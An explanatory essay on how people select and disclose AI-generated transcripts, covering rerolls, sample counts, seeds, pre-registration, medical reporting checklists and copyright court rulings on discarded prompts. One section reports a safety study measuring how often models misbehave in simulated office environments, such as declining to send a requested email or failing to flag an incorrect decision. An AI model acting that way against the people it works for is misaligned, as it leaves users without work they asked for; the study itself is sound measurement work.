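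Under Indian law, the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created". India's Copyright Office interpreted that phrase on 31 August 2026, when it rejected Thaler's application there. According to The Indian Express' *AI can create a work, but can it be its author?*, the office held that authorship depends on responsibility for bringing the work into existence, whatever tool produced the final expression. The office had let Thaler name himself as the author, but he insisted on naming his machine. An explorer who made 200 choices might therefore count as the author of an essay in India but only as its compiler in the United States.

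### Why copyright is only part of the answer

Copyright determines who can stop other people from copying a text. It doesn't protect ideas, which are mainly what Janus claims to have contributed to "Language Ex Machina". It also doesn't determine who is responsible for a text, since an explorer can harm someone by publishing an essay even if they hold no copyright in its sentences.

Copyright also doesn't depend on whether someone else would have produced the same thing. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes an example from the Copyright Office's manual in which ten members of a photography club take pictures of the Washington Monument on the same afternoon. The Office will register all ten pictures, even though some are remarkably similar. Another Midjourney user would be very unlikely to have arrived at Allen's picture, but the Office still won't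 treat Allen as the author of the generated part.

A registration is also weak evidence of how someone made a work. According to PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted*, the system runs more or less on trust because it is hard to prove that a model generated something. The Office registered *Zarya of the Dawn* before it discovered that a model had generated the images.

### A book by a computer

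The cover of *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* (1984) gives the author's name as Racter, a computer program by William Chamberlain and Thomas Etter that generated English prose. In one passage, the narrator says, "More than iron, more than lead, more than gold I need electricity," then adds that it needs electricity more than lamb or lettuce, and needs it for its dreams.

A program of that period could not have learned to express this longing from millions of books, as a modern model might. Racter filled gaps in sentence templates, and its reputation for sophistication was probably exaggerated. People had to write the templates and decide which results were worth printing. Chamberlain and Etter supplied some of the language, so they had more control over the content than an explorer who only chooses, and the joke about a computer that craves electricity was most likely theirs.

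Readers in 1984 couldn't easily find this out, because the version of Racter that went on sale that year was not the expanded version that had generated the book. The magazine *Omni* had bought a story by Racter in January 1980, before the story existed, and supported work on the program in return. Its editors evidently trusted Chamberlain and Etter to get a story out of the program by some means.

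### Two ways to credit the wrong party

Someone who takes Racter's need for electricity as a machine's own feeling is mistaking a person's idea for the program's character. Readers can more easily make the same mistake about a language model when an explorer hides how they chose its replies. If the explorer keeps only the saddest ones, the model seems sad, although much of the sadness comes from what the explorer wanted to read. Users who reroll every cold reply can likewise fool themselves into thinking a model is warm.

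The opposite mistake is to credit the explorer with the model's inventions. This is most likely when a text appears under a person's name and the model's part in it is unclear. When the reader who had taken the style of "Language Ex Machina" for academic prose learned the truth, they asked whether Janus had intended the style or the machine had produced it. Anyone who never learned the truth would have credited Janus with the style and with looking up the invented Feynman quotation. Allen withheld his prompts from the Copyright Office because disclosing them might be like explaining a magic trick, which then seems "far less impressive". As a result, the Office couldn't compare what he had asked for with what Midjourney had added.

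A reader can make both mistakes about the same text. The lighthouse essay's gloom came from the explorer and its setting from the model, but a reader might assume the reverse. A label such as "written by AI" corrects the error about the setting but makes the error about the gloom more likely.

Telling readers about the choosing removes the basis for both mistakes. A person who publishes "the strangest things I got from a model this year" can discard 10,000 replies without deceiving anyone, because the title makes clear that the replies aren't typical. Poets who assemble poems from newspaper headlines are in the same position. However, any conclusions the explorer draws must also take the choosing into account. Someone who admits to picking the saddest replies but presents them as proof that the model is unhappy is still misleading readers about the model.

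"Language Ex Machina" is a borderline case because readers could put off opening the disclosure. Once they open it, they have no reason to mistake the essay for what code-davinci-002 usually writes, whatever they think of its quality.

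## What to record and disclose

An explorer who waits until a session is over to write a disclosure will have lost some of the facts. Chat products don't show a tally of rerolls, a deleted branch may leave no trace in a Loom file, and few people can say a week later how many sessions they abandoned. It makes sense to record everything during the session and decide later how much to publish, because an explorer often doesn't know in advance whether a session will end up as a joke, a story or evidence.

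### Which model, when, and with what settings

"ChatGPT" and "Claude" are products that have run on many models, while an identifier such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 names a single release. With the identifier, a reader can put the same question to the same model, look up other people's results with it, and know that any difference in the answer isn't due to testing a different model.

The model an explorer selects isn't always the one that replies. When safeguards block a request to one of Anthropic's most capable models, a different model may answer instead. According to an Anthropic help page, the substitute is currently Opus 5 for biology and chemistry questions and Opus 4.8 for some hacking questions. A transcript about viruses could therefore contain replies from two models. Programmers can often catch such switches by saving the complete response, not just the text. OpenAI's responses,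 for example, include the model's name, the time, and a "system fingerprint", a code for the server configuration.

The date matters because companies change their products without renaming them. A reader can use it to work out which version of a product the explorer used and what the company has changed since. A reader who can't get a similar reply needs that information to know whether to suspect the explorer's choosing or an update. Separate dates for each part of a transcript also show where sessions were joined, as they did for the LaMDA interview.

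The sampling settings show how readily unlikely words were drawn. In Neo4j's example with three candidate words, the least likely word was nearly 12 times as likely at temperature 2 as at 0.5, so strange wording is less significant at a high temperature. Other settings can change a text more directly. OpenAI's interface lets a programmer raise or lower the score of any token before each draw, and a large enough penalty effectively bans it. An explorer who banned the tokens that usually open a disclaimer would get far fewer disclaimers, and the transcript would look normal. A length limit can also be misleading, because a reply that breaks off at "I have never told anyone that" may only have run out of tokens. A reader could confirm this from the stopping reason in the saved response.

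Explorers should record the default settings too, because these differ between models. For example, some models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before they reply. If a programmer doesn't set it, Anthropic uses high effort for Claude Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Everything the model saw

The full context includes the system prompt, the user's saved instructions, memories from earlier chats, attached files, search results and all the earlier turns, including those the explorer won't publish. A reader needs all of this to tell whether the model introduced an idea or picked it up from the context, and to separate the model's habits from the explorer's instructions.

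Explorers can easily forget instructions they saved months earlier. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announce a tool that lets companies retrieve the instructions each employee has saved in Claude, but individuals have to remember to copy their own. The simplest solution is to work in a new chat with memory and saved instructions switched off, and to disclose that. In Loom, the hidden memory can differ from node to node, so one copy at the top of the log isn't enough.

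The explorer may not have access to some of the context, such as a chat product's system prompt or the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude's reasoning reaches programmers as encrypted blocks, which they send back with each new turn so that the model can use its earlier reasoning. An explorer can save these blocks but can't read them, so even a complete log lacks a readable version of reasoning that may have influenced later replies.

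This also limits what a reader can do with the log. On Anthropic's newest models, the blocks work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. If a reader loads a published log into their own account and continues the conversation, Anthropic's system drops the reasoning, so the model continues from a different context even though the visible text is the same.

### Discarded replies, abandoned sessions and cuts

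Explorers should give a sample count for each published reply, not just a total. Forty samples for ten replies could mean four for each, or one for each of nine ordinary replies and 31 for an alarming one. Separate counts let a reader estimate how much selection affected each reply. The counts should include alternatives that the model listed in a single message. Explorers should also record the prompt wordings they rejected, because trying ten wordings and keeping the one that worked is a kind of selection.

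The sample count for a published session can be accurate and still leave out most of the selection, because the explorer may have discarded other sessions. Suppose a model expresses a fear of deletion in 5% of sessions. An explorer who starts 20 sessions and never rerolls has a 64% chance of getting at least one session with that fear, and can truthfully publish it with a sample count of one for every reply. To judge how much selection took place, readers need to know how many sessions the explorer abandoned and, briefly, why.

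The sample count shows how much choosing the explorer did, but readers also need the selection rule to know which features the explorer favored. If they know the explorer kept the saddest replies, they can discount the sadness but may still find it interesting that trains keep coming up. "I kept the best ones" is too vague, because "best" might mean funniest or most disturbing. An explorer who had no fixed rule can say that and describe what they tended to like. If their taste changed halfway through, they should say where.

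Readers need the original wording of any edited text, because a mark like those in the LaMDA interview shows only that something changed. They also need to know where each cut was made, how long the missing text was, and whether it was in the model's context. Without these details, they can't tell whether a reply answers the text shown before it or text that was cut.

### Three ways to publish a log

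The full log contains most of these items, but few people will read it all. An explorer can publish the linear session (the path from the first prompt to the last reply), publish the whole tree, or print a random unselected reply beside each chosen one. The table compares these three options for a session of 40 passages, each about 75 words long and chosen from eight samples.

| Form of log | Length | What readers can check | Effort for the explorer | Privacy |
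|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear session | 3,000 words | Missing turns, joins and changes of order | Very little | Exposes everything the explorer typed along the path |
| Whole tree | 24,000 words | All of that, plus every rejected passage | Little, if the software saves the tree | Also exposes abandoned tangents |
| Chosen passages, each with one random sibling | 6,000 words | How the chosen passages differ from the rest | A program has to pick the siblings | Adds little, since the siblings continue text already on display |

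The linear session is pleasant to read but contains no evidence of rerolling. The tree contains nearly all the evidence, but most readers need a program to search it. Readers can open a saved tree in socketteer's Loom. Some similar tools store the tree only in the user's browser until the user exports it, so it is worth exporting the tree before closing the window.

Printing siblings is usually the best compromise. A reader who sees a tearful passage next to a matter-of-fact one learns more about the selection than they would from a description of it. A program should pick the siblings, because an explorer could choose weak ones to make the published passage look remarkable, or similar ones to make it look typical.

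Even random siblings give a slightly unfair picture of the model, because the explorer has already removed the favourite. If the explorer always keeps the top-ranked of $n$ samples, a random reject ranks, on average, above this fraction of what the model might write:

$$\frac{n}{2(n+1)}$$

That is 44% for eight samples and 33% for two, while an ordinary draw averages 50%. The explorer can avoid this by having the program pick from all the samples, including the chosen one, or by generating a new reply at each point after the session.

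Siblings sampled late in a session also depend on all the earlier choices. If the thirtieth passage and its sibling are both gloomy, the 29 choices before them may be the reason. An explorer with limited space should therefore print several siblings of the first reply, because these come closest to showing how the model behaves before any selection.

Readers still have to trust that the log is genuine, since anyone can alter a text file. Watermarks may eventually help a little. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a method that uses a secret key and the preceding words to settle some choices between equally suitable words. Someone with the key can then estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved in a text. But the method can't distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. It also can't reveal selection, because discarded replies carry the same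 watermark as published ones.

### What a seed can repeat

The rest of the log is necessary even with a seed, because a seed regenerates the same text only if everything else stays the same, including the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its probabilities), the context, the settings, the software and the way the chips round their arithmetic. Repeating a conversation also requires every prompt in order and a seed for every reply.

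The rounding alone can prevent an exact repeat. Thinking Machines ran the Feynman prompt 1,000 times with no random draws for a seed to control and got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. If an explorer had published that text with every setting, a reader who ran the prompt once on the same servers would have had about an 8% chance of getting it. Failing to reproduce a transcript is therefore weak evidence that someone faked it. The explorer also couldn't have recorded the cause of the differences, because they came from other people's requests.

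Explorers who run a model on their own machines have more control. In one test, a small Qwen model took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts with Thinking Machines' method of keeping the arithmetic constant, and 26 seconds without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a free program for running models, that slows it by about 34% on average. This version also accepts a separate seed for each request, so samples drawn at temperatures above 0 can be repeated too. A different chip or software version can still change the numbers, so an explorer should record the chip, the software version and the seed.

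### Which companies accept seeds

Companies that accept seeds don't guarantee that the same seed will produce the same reply. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) offered "(mostly) consistent outputs". OpenAI has since marked the setting as deprecated, and a user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that the company's newer Responses interface has no seed setting. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises a best effort. The Japanese version, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, includes a recent example that passes a seed to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

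Microsoft also promises only a best effort at repeatable results on its Azure service, and warns that they are generally less repeatable when the programmer allows longer replies. Cohere states that the same seed in consecutive requests will produce the same tokens, but adds that this may no longer hold after model updates.

Anthropic provides an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's models. As of 2025, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* listed the seed among the settings this interface ignores. Ignored settings don't cause errors, so an explorer who switched a program from GPT to Claude could log and publish seeds that had no effect. An explorer can check by sending the same request twice at high temperature, with the same seed, and comparing the replies. Differences would suggest that the seed has little effect.

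A seed is useless once a company withdraws the model. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement from its own API for 30 November 2026, so it is probably too late to repeat Smith's 105 consecutive "Amara"s there. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* guarantees that model's availability only until 1 September 2027, a year after its launch. An explorer can keep a copy of an open model's weights, but for a closed model the log may be the only surviving record.

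### Picking the seed afterwards

Even if a published seed reproduces a reply exactly, the explorer may have selected that reply from many. Suppose one reply in 100 is menacing. An explorer who tries seeds 1 to 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one menacing reply. If seed 73 produces one, the explorer can publish that seed, and every reader who uses it will get the same reply, even though the explorer picked it from 100. A seed of 1 looks less suspicious, but the explorer may have kept that seed and tried 100 wordings of the prompt.

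To find out how typical a reply is, readers need the context and the settings so that they can draw their own samples while the model is still available. They don't need the seed for this.

To rule out selection, the explorer has to decide what to publish before seeing any replies. For example, they could commit to publishing all 20 replies from one model to one prompt, using seeds 1 to 20. If the company doesn't let them set seeds, they could commit to a stopping rule, such as five sessions of ten turns each with no rerolls, and publish all five.

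Without a stopping rule, an explorer can keep sampling until the results look good. Suppose half of a model's replies are warm. A batch of ten has a 17% chance of containing seven or more warm ones. An explorer who samples up to five batches has a 61% chance of getting one like that to report, and may sincerely believe that any disappointing batches before it were just practice.

Readers also need to know that the explorer made the plan before sampling the replies. The explorer can show this by posting the plan publicly with a date. If they don't want to reveal the prompt yet, they can post a hash of the plan, which is a short code computed from the file. Changing even one character of the file would change the code, so anyone can confirm that the plan released later is the original. But the explorer could still have tested seeds 1 to 20 before posting anything. A careful explorer therefore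 derives the seeds from a number that doesn't exist yet, such as the result of next Saturday's lottery. Posting every plan in the same public place also makes it harder to make ten plans and mention only the one that worked.

Few people would want to hold a real conversation under such rules, and most interesting transcripts start by accident. People can still explore freely first, then write a plan and test what they found on new samples.

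### How much to disclose

How much to disclose depends on what the explorer claims. For a poem or a story, it is usually enough to say that a model generated the text and a person chose among its outputs, without giving reroll counts. The note can go at the end, or behind a link as with "Language Ex Machina", if reading it first would spoil the effect. Such a note is no longer enough when the explorer, or anyone else, cites the piece as evidence of what the model is like.

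A single sample can prove that a model can say something. Readers need the model, the settings, the full context and every edit to rule out that the explorer asked for the words or typed them. They also need the sample count, because an explorer who draws enough samples can get a model to produce almost any short sentence. Many ordinary users will see something like a reply that took three draws, but very few will see something like one that took 10,000.

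A transcript cannot show that a model tends to say something, however thoroughly the explorer documents it. That claim is about a base rate, so supporting it requires a fixed number of unselected samples from each of several stated contexts, with every result counted. The transcript can then illustrate the finding, provided the explorer says whether it is typical or extreme. Research, medicine and the courts have their own rules for some of these situations.

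A disclosure also has to stay attached to the text. A note under a screenshot is lost when someone shares only the image, so the image itself should include the most important facts, even if only in a single line such as "Best of 12 replies, full log linked."

### A statement that works and one that doesn't

The following statement describes an invented session with an invented model, and all its numbers are invented.

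> I talked to Example-Chat 3 (release of 14 September 2026) through its programming interface on 2 and 3 October 2026. The temperature was 1, and I left the other settings at their defaults, which are in the log. The system prompt was "You are a thoughtful conversation partner." The model had no memory of earlier chats and no files or tools. I held six sessions that began with the same question and publish part of the fifth. I dropped the other five because the answers were short and factual. The eight published replies took 31 samples, in this order: 1, 1, 2, 3, 12, 4, 6 and 2. I kept whichever reply sounded most personal. None of the 11 samples I rejected for the fifth reply, which is about the empty theatre, mentioned a theatre. Between the third and fourth replies I cut two exchanges about my job (about 200 words), which the model had in its context. I accepted its first reply both times.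 I corrected one spelling mistake in a question ("thaeter" to "theater") and changed nothing in the replies. The linked log contains all six sessions and every discarded reply, with names and the exchanges about my job removed. I had no way to set a seed. The transcript shows something this model can write after this conversation, but I haven't measured how often it does.

An explorer could describe the same session like this:

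> This is a real conversation with an AI. I regenerated a few times and trimmed it for length, but every word of the replies is the model's own.

The second version would mislead almost everyone, though nothing in it is clearly false. "A few times" covers 23 discarded replies, 11 of them at the point readers will remember best. "An AI" could be any model with any system prompt. Readers can't tell from "trimmed for length" that the model had been discussing the explorer's job, and the second version omits the five abandoned sessions. The last clause reassures readers that the explorer didn't type the replies, but most of the explorer's influence came from choosing them.

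### Long logs, private logs and lost counts

Explorers have good reasons not to publish everything. Someone who discussed their divorce in between two questions about consciousness may not want strangers to read about it, and the former spouse never agreed to appear in the log. The explorer can cut that passage and mark the gap, or show the full log to someone readers trust. Other readers still can't see what was cut. If the passage came before a gloomy reply, they can't rule it out as the cause, so the explorer should make a weaker claim about what caused the reply.

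Length is a smaller problem, because the published transcript can link to the log for the few readers who want to check a particular point. Everyone else can rely on the disclosure statement and a handful of the other sampled replies.

People don't count their rerolls in the middle of a conversation, and asking them to may spoil it. They can instead set a limit beforehand, such as four draws per turn, which gives readers a maximum without any counting. Explorers who write their own programs can have the program count. Even a rough numerical estimate is more useful than "a few". If a reply took between 10 and 30 samples, for example, choosing it carried at most 3.3 to 4.9 bits, which is a fairly narrow range.

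### No sample is neutral

Another objection is that there are no unselected replies to compare with. The developer's training and system prompt have already made some replies more likely than others, so it seems odd to ask only the explorer to account for their part in the selection.

The objection is a good reason not to treat a first reply as the model's true voice, but the explorer's disclosure is still useful. The developer's choices affect everyone who uses that model with that system prompt, while the explorer's affect one transcript. A reader who knows what the explorer did can compare the transcript with what the same model usually writes in the same context, no matter how the developer trained it.

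The developer's choices matter much more if the explorer claims to have found what the model would say without its training as an assistant. The explorer can't settle that claim through disclosure, because the company holds the relevant records. Comparing the model with its base model would help, where one is available, but a base model may write in many voices, and none of them is necessarily the one the explorer claims to have found. People who reroll stiff replies in search of a model's real character can state their selection rule: "I discarded replies that sounded like disclaimers." Readers who think the disclaimers were just as much the model's own can then take the discarded replies into account.

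## Disclosure rules in research, medicine and the courts

OpenAI published sample counts with generated texts before ChatGPT existed, when it introduced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The announcement contained eight texts by the model. Above each one, OpenAI noted which words a person had typed, which the model had written, and how many tries it had taken.

| Opening typed by a person | Label |
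|---|---|
| Someone steals nuclear material from a train | First try |
| OpenAI's own description of GPT-2 | First try |
| Legolas and Gimli attack some orcs | First try |
| Someone catches Miley Cyrus shoplifting | Second try |
| A homework question on the US Civil War | 5 tries |
| Scientists discover unicorns that speak English | 10 tries |
| John F. Kennedy returns as a robot and gives a speech | 25 tries |
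| A rant against recycling | 25 tries |

That makes 70 tries for eight texts. The unicorn story, probably the best known of them, took ten tries. It reads like a real news report, although GPT-2 gives each unicorn four horns.

A label such as "25 tries" is ambiguous about what OpenAI did. If it stopped at the first good text, perhaps one text in 25 was good enough, which would make the shift about 4.6 bits. If it generated 25 texts and kept the best, the shift is at most 3.3 bits, and many of the other 24 may have been nearly as good. The technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, removes this ambiguity for the unicorn text. Its caption describes the text as cherry-picked from 10 samples and gives the sampling setting, under which the software drew each token from the 40 most likely.

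The labels count only the continuations of a given opening. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that it had also chosen which samples to show, which it called "meta-cherry-picking", though it believed the samples were fairly representative. It didn't say there how many openings it had tried. If it tried 20 (an invented figure) and printed the best eight, that choice carries up to 17 bits, slightly more than the 16 bits for all the labelled tries together.

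Readers did have more information than the chosen texts. OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 wrote something "reasonable", by OpenAI's own undefined standard, about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and warned that it could do badly on technical ones. The paper also prints continuations of articles picked at random. In May 2019, OpenAI released about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model size and sampling setting, so anyone could see what GPT-2 usually wrote. Very few of the screenshots people share today come with this much context.

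### Counts for every model and environment

Sample counts matter more when a transcript is meant to show that a model is dangerous. Critics have called research on AI misbehaviour anecdotal, because much of it consists of striking examples without proper comparisons. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tried to do better in *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated environments, mostly office jobs such as sorting email or reviewing security alerts. Each environment gives the model a chance to do something people would disapprove of, and another language model judges whether it did. The researchers published the transcripts and a count for every pair of model and environment.

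| Model | Environments with no cases | Highest rate in any environment | All environments pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 of 11 | 1,326 of 2,498 (53%) | 2,947 of 33,217 (9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 11 | 344 of 2,420 (14%) | 532 of 8,307 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | 10 of 11 | 678 of 2,248 (30%) | 678 of 7,557 (9%) |

In one environment, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 1,076 samples, which puts its true rate of misbehavior there below about 0.3%. In another, it misbehaved more than half the time. A transcript from either environment would badly mislead readers about how the model behaves in the other.

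The 53% comes from an environment in which an employee asks the model to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and the model counts as misbehaving if it doesn't send it. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification instead, with reasoning the researchers didn't consider obviously misaligned. These models almost always sent the email unless other messages in the environment set up a conflict between the model's goals and those of the people it worked for. A rate averaged over versions with and without that conflict therefore doesn't show how often the models fail to send the email in either one.

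All of GPT-5's cases came from one environment, where it had to compile a review and should have flagged an incorrect automated decision. The researchers warn that GPT-5 may have misunderstood the task in some of these cases. Quoting only the pooled 9% would hide this and make GPT-5 look about as prone to misbehave as Sonnet 4.5.

Uneven sampling also skews the pooled figures. The researchers drew more samples in some environments than in others to get the most precise estimates from a limited budget. Two thirds of Opus 4.5's samples came from the only two environments where it misbehaved, so its pooled rate is 6.4%, while the average of its 11 separate rates is 1.8%.

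Even complete counts don't remove every kind of selection, because researchers also design the environments. The first versions typically produced no misbehaviour, so the researchers modified them until some appeared. This resembles OpenAI's meta-cherry-picking, with contexts chosen instead of replies, and it can create false findings. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario in which the model faces a threat until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour. They might conclude that the threat was the cause, when they had tuned the rest of the scenario to produce misbehaviour with the threat in place.

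Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. They reduced the risk by testing each change on randomly chosen models and random combinations of conditions, and by registering their plan in advance. An appendix lists where they departed from the plan, for example by dropping three models that cost too much. They still caution that the environments are unusually likely to provoke misbehaviour, so their rates may not apply to ordinary use.

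AI companies also combine excerpts with rates in system cards, the reports they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes conversations between two copies of the model with little or no instruction. It quotes the copies thanking each other effusively, slipping into Sanskrit and trading spiral emojis. The card also gives rates, without which these excerpts would look like the strangest moments from a large set. Anthropic analysed 200 such conversations of 30 turns each, and the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average.

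The count shows that the subject of the excerpts is typical, but it is weaker evidence that their blissful tone is, since two models could discuss consciousness for 30 turns in a dry tone. The card also reports that in automated tests where the model had a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations reached a similar state within 50 turns. The behaviour is therefore common when two copies talk without an assigned task, but much less common when the model has a task or role.

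### What medical checklists ask for

Many medical studies test whether a chatbot answers clinical questions correctly. The result can depend heavily on how many times researchers ask each question and how they combine the replies. Suppose a chatbot gets a question right 60% of the time, and researchers ask it three times. If they count at least one correct reply as a success, the chatbot succeeds 94% of the time. If they take the majority answer, the figure is 65%, and if they require three correct replies, it is 22%.

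Three recent guidelines tell researchers what to report about such choices. The shortest is MI-CLEAR-LLM, a 2024 checklist for studies of the accuracy of language models in healthcare. It asks for the exact prompts, how the researchers tested and refined them, and whether each question started a new chat. It also asks how the researchers handled randomness, including how many times they asked each question and how they combined the answers. Researchers can satisfy this last item with numbers and a description, without publishing every reply.

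CHART, a 2025 guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice, goes further and asks for all of the chatbot's responses. It also asks for the date and place of the queries, because chatbots change over time and may behave differently in different countries. TRIPOD-LLM, published the same year, covers a wider range of medical uses. It asks researchers to report settings such as the temperature and seed, and how they designed and selected their prompts.

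Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025) checked 159 studies from leading medical journals against the MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist. All of the studies named the model, and nearly all gave its version. About half gave the exact wording of their prompts, and only 15% clearly explained how they had handled randomness. Most of these studies must predate the checklist, so the review measures the habits the checklist was meant to change, and later studies may do better. Most of the researchers probably asked each question once and reported the answer, but readers can't confirm that.

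### The novelists' failed prompts

In American lawsuits over AI and copyright, one side often has a strong reason to hide its discarded samples, and the other has as much reason to demand them. The novelist Paul Tremblay, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors sued OpenAI for training its models on their books. Their lawyers had asked ChatGPT to summarise the books, and attached summaries to the complaint as evidence that OpenAI had copied the books.

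OpenAI requested all the prompts and outputs from the lawyers' tests, including those that didn't support the authors' case, along with their account details. The authors offered only the full conversations behind the summaries they had attached. OpenAI objected that these were "their preferred, cherry-picked results".

On 24 June 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the authors to give OpenAI all their tests, including the failed ones, and their account settings. eDiscovery Today's *Prompts and Outputs Must Be Produced, Court Rules* (2024) quotes the order at length. The dispute was about the work product doctrine, which generally lets lawyers keep material they prepare for a lawsuit from the other side. Illman held that failed tests and account settings were closer to facts than to legal opinions, and the doctrine protects facts less strongly. He also held that the authors had given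 up any protection by putting some of their tests in the complaint, so they had to let OpenAI examine the rest.

The authors argued that OpenAI could question ChatGPT itself. Illman replied that OpenAI couldn't replicate the authors' results without knowing the settings and the exact prompts. With both, OpenAI could have run each prompt many times and measured how often ChatGPT produced an accurate summary.

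District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overturned the order on 8 August, about six weeks after it was issued, in a ruling quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024). She found that the prompts contained the lawyers' "mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT". Such opinion work product is almost impossible to obtain, because the other side must show that the lawyers' thinking is itself an issue in the case and that it has a compelling need for the material. OpenAI had shown neither, so attaching some summaries to the complaint didn't oblige the authors to reveal the other tests.

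The ruling makes sense for the prompts, because a list of everything the lawyers tried would reveal a lot about their strategy. The reasoning is less convincing for a count of failures. If the lawyers had disclosed only that, say, 12 of their 60 tests had worked, OpenAI would have learned how selective they had been but very little about their thinking. However, OpenAI had asked for far more than a count.

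Zolner and Farrior (2025) argue in *Uncharted Waters* that lawyers can strengthen their claim to protection by clearly including their own impressions and opinions in their prompts. Lawyers whose judgement has shaped the output therefore have a better case for disclosing less, although researchers in the same position need to report more.

### Lyrics, newspapers and random samples

The next major ruling came in a case brought by music publishers, who accuse Anthropic of training Claude on their song lyrics. The publishers had handed over 4,659 pairs of prompts and outputs, which they said were all the pairs they had relied on. Anthropic also wanted the pairs they had not relied on. It argued that the publishers' allegation that Claude reproduced lyrics easily and on a massive scale would be untrue if each success had required hundreds of failures.

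In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (N.D. Cal. 2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen agreed with Martínez-Olguín that the work product doctrine protects failed prompts. The publishers had lost some of that protection by relying on their successful prompts, because a party may not use protected material to support its case while withholding related material as privileged. But so far they had cited the outputs only as examples of infringement, and it was unclear how they would prove that Claude reproduced lyrics easily. The judge refused Anthropic's request as too broad but left it free to ask again for the facts behind specific claims.

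This resembles the distinction between showing that a model can do something and showing that it tends to. A single reproduced lyric can be evidence of copying no matter how many attempts failed. But once the publishers use their tests to show that Claude produces lyrics easily, the failed attempts are also evidence.

The same order settled a second dispute, over how often Claude's ordinary users received lyrics. The judge required Anthropic to produce five million pairs of prompts and outputs, selected at random from its records. The experts on both sides expected about six relevant pairs in every 100,000. For a behaviour with rate $p$, the standard formula for the number of samples is

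$$n = \frac{z^2(1-p)}{p\,e^2}$$

Here $e$ is the margin of error as a fraction of the rate, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Anthropic had proposed a margin of 25%, which would require about a million pairs, and the publishers had proposed 5%, which would require over 25 million. The judge settled on about 11.3%, which requires five million. A sample of that size should contain around 300 relevant pairs, give or take 34. The same formula applies to an explorer who wants to measure rare behaviour, although few claims about a transcript need this much precision.

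Half of the pairs had to come from the four weeks before the lawsuit and half from the five months after it. Anyone who wanted a rate for the whole period would have to weight the two halves. Anthropic may mark the pairs as confidential to protect its users' privacy, which would prevent the public from repeating the analysis.

A well-known complaint about hidden attempts comes from OpenAI's dispute with *The New York Times*. According to the memorandum OpenAI (2024) filed in response, the newspaper included in its lawsuit 100 examples in which it said a version of GPT-4 had reproduced several paragraphs of its articles. OpenAI alleged that the *Times* had paid someone to "hack" its products and had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to produce the examples, in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024). The *Times* disputed the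 hacking accusation in its own filing, Bloomberg Law reported.

If there were 20,000 attempts, the newspaper got one published example for every 200. That would be good evidence that ordinary readers rarely get *Times* articles out of ChatGPT by accident, but poor evidence that the model hadn't memorised them. At 3.7 bits per token, a passage of 200 tokens carries about 740 bits, while choosing one output from 20,000 supplies at most 14. Nobody could get several matching paragraphs by luck just by sampling repeatedly, so the wording must have come from the model's training or from the prompts. Seeing the prompts is necessary to find out which, and the number of attempts matters much less.

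In September 2024, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused OpenAI's request for records of exactly how The New York Times had produced the outputs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Force NYT to Hand Over Reporters’ Notes, Judge Says* (2024). In October the court rejected a motion for the newspaper's prompts and outputs, but Zolner and Farrior note that it did so without prejudice, which allows OpenAI to try again.

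As in the lyrics case, the court looked for evidence of ordinary use in the company's records. In 2025 an order in the related case *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* required OpenAI to draw two simple random samples from its logs of American ChatGPT users. That November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million anonymised logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025).

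These rulings give much less protection to people who experiment without a lawyer. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled on documents that a client had generated with an AI tool and later sent to his lawyers. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) explains that neither the work product doctrine nor attorney-client privilege covered them. The client hadn't acted on his lawyers' instructions, the documents didn't reflect their strategy, and under the tool's terms, what users submitted wasn't confidential. An ordinary explorer who ends up in court would probably find it hard to keep a full log private, though the case wasn't about discarded samples.

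### Who has to show the discarded samples

| Setting | Must the person who chose show the discarded samples? | What others can see |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's announcement | No, OpenAI gave the number of tries voluntarily | Counts for each text, and a large set of other outputs |
| AI safety research | No general rule | In *Propensity Inference*, the transcripts and all the counts |
| Medicine | Under CHART, yes; under MI-CLEAR-LLM, only the number of queries and how the researchers combined the answers | Often less than the guidelines ask for |
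| American copyright cases | So far no, if lawyers did the testing | The outputs a party relies on, and sometimes random samples of ordinary use |

Of the three fields, the courts require the least disclosure from the person who selected the examples, but their procedure partly makes up for this. Each side knows that the other selected its examples to win, and has lawyers and experts to challenge them. A judge can order a random sample from a company's logs and punish a party that withholds it. A doctor who reads a study of a medical chatbot has no such powers, so the researchers have to volunteer how they chose the replies.

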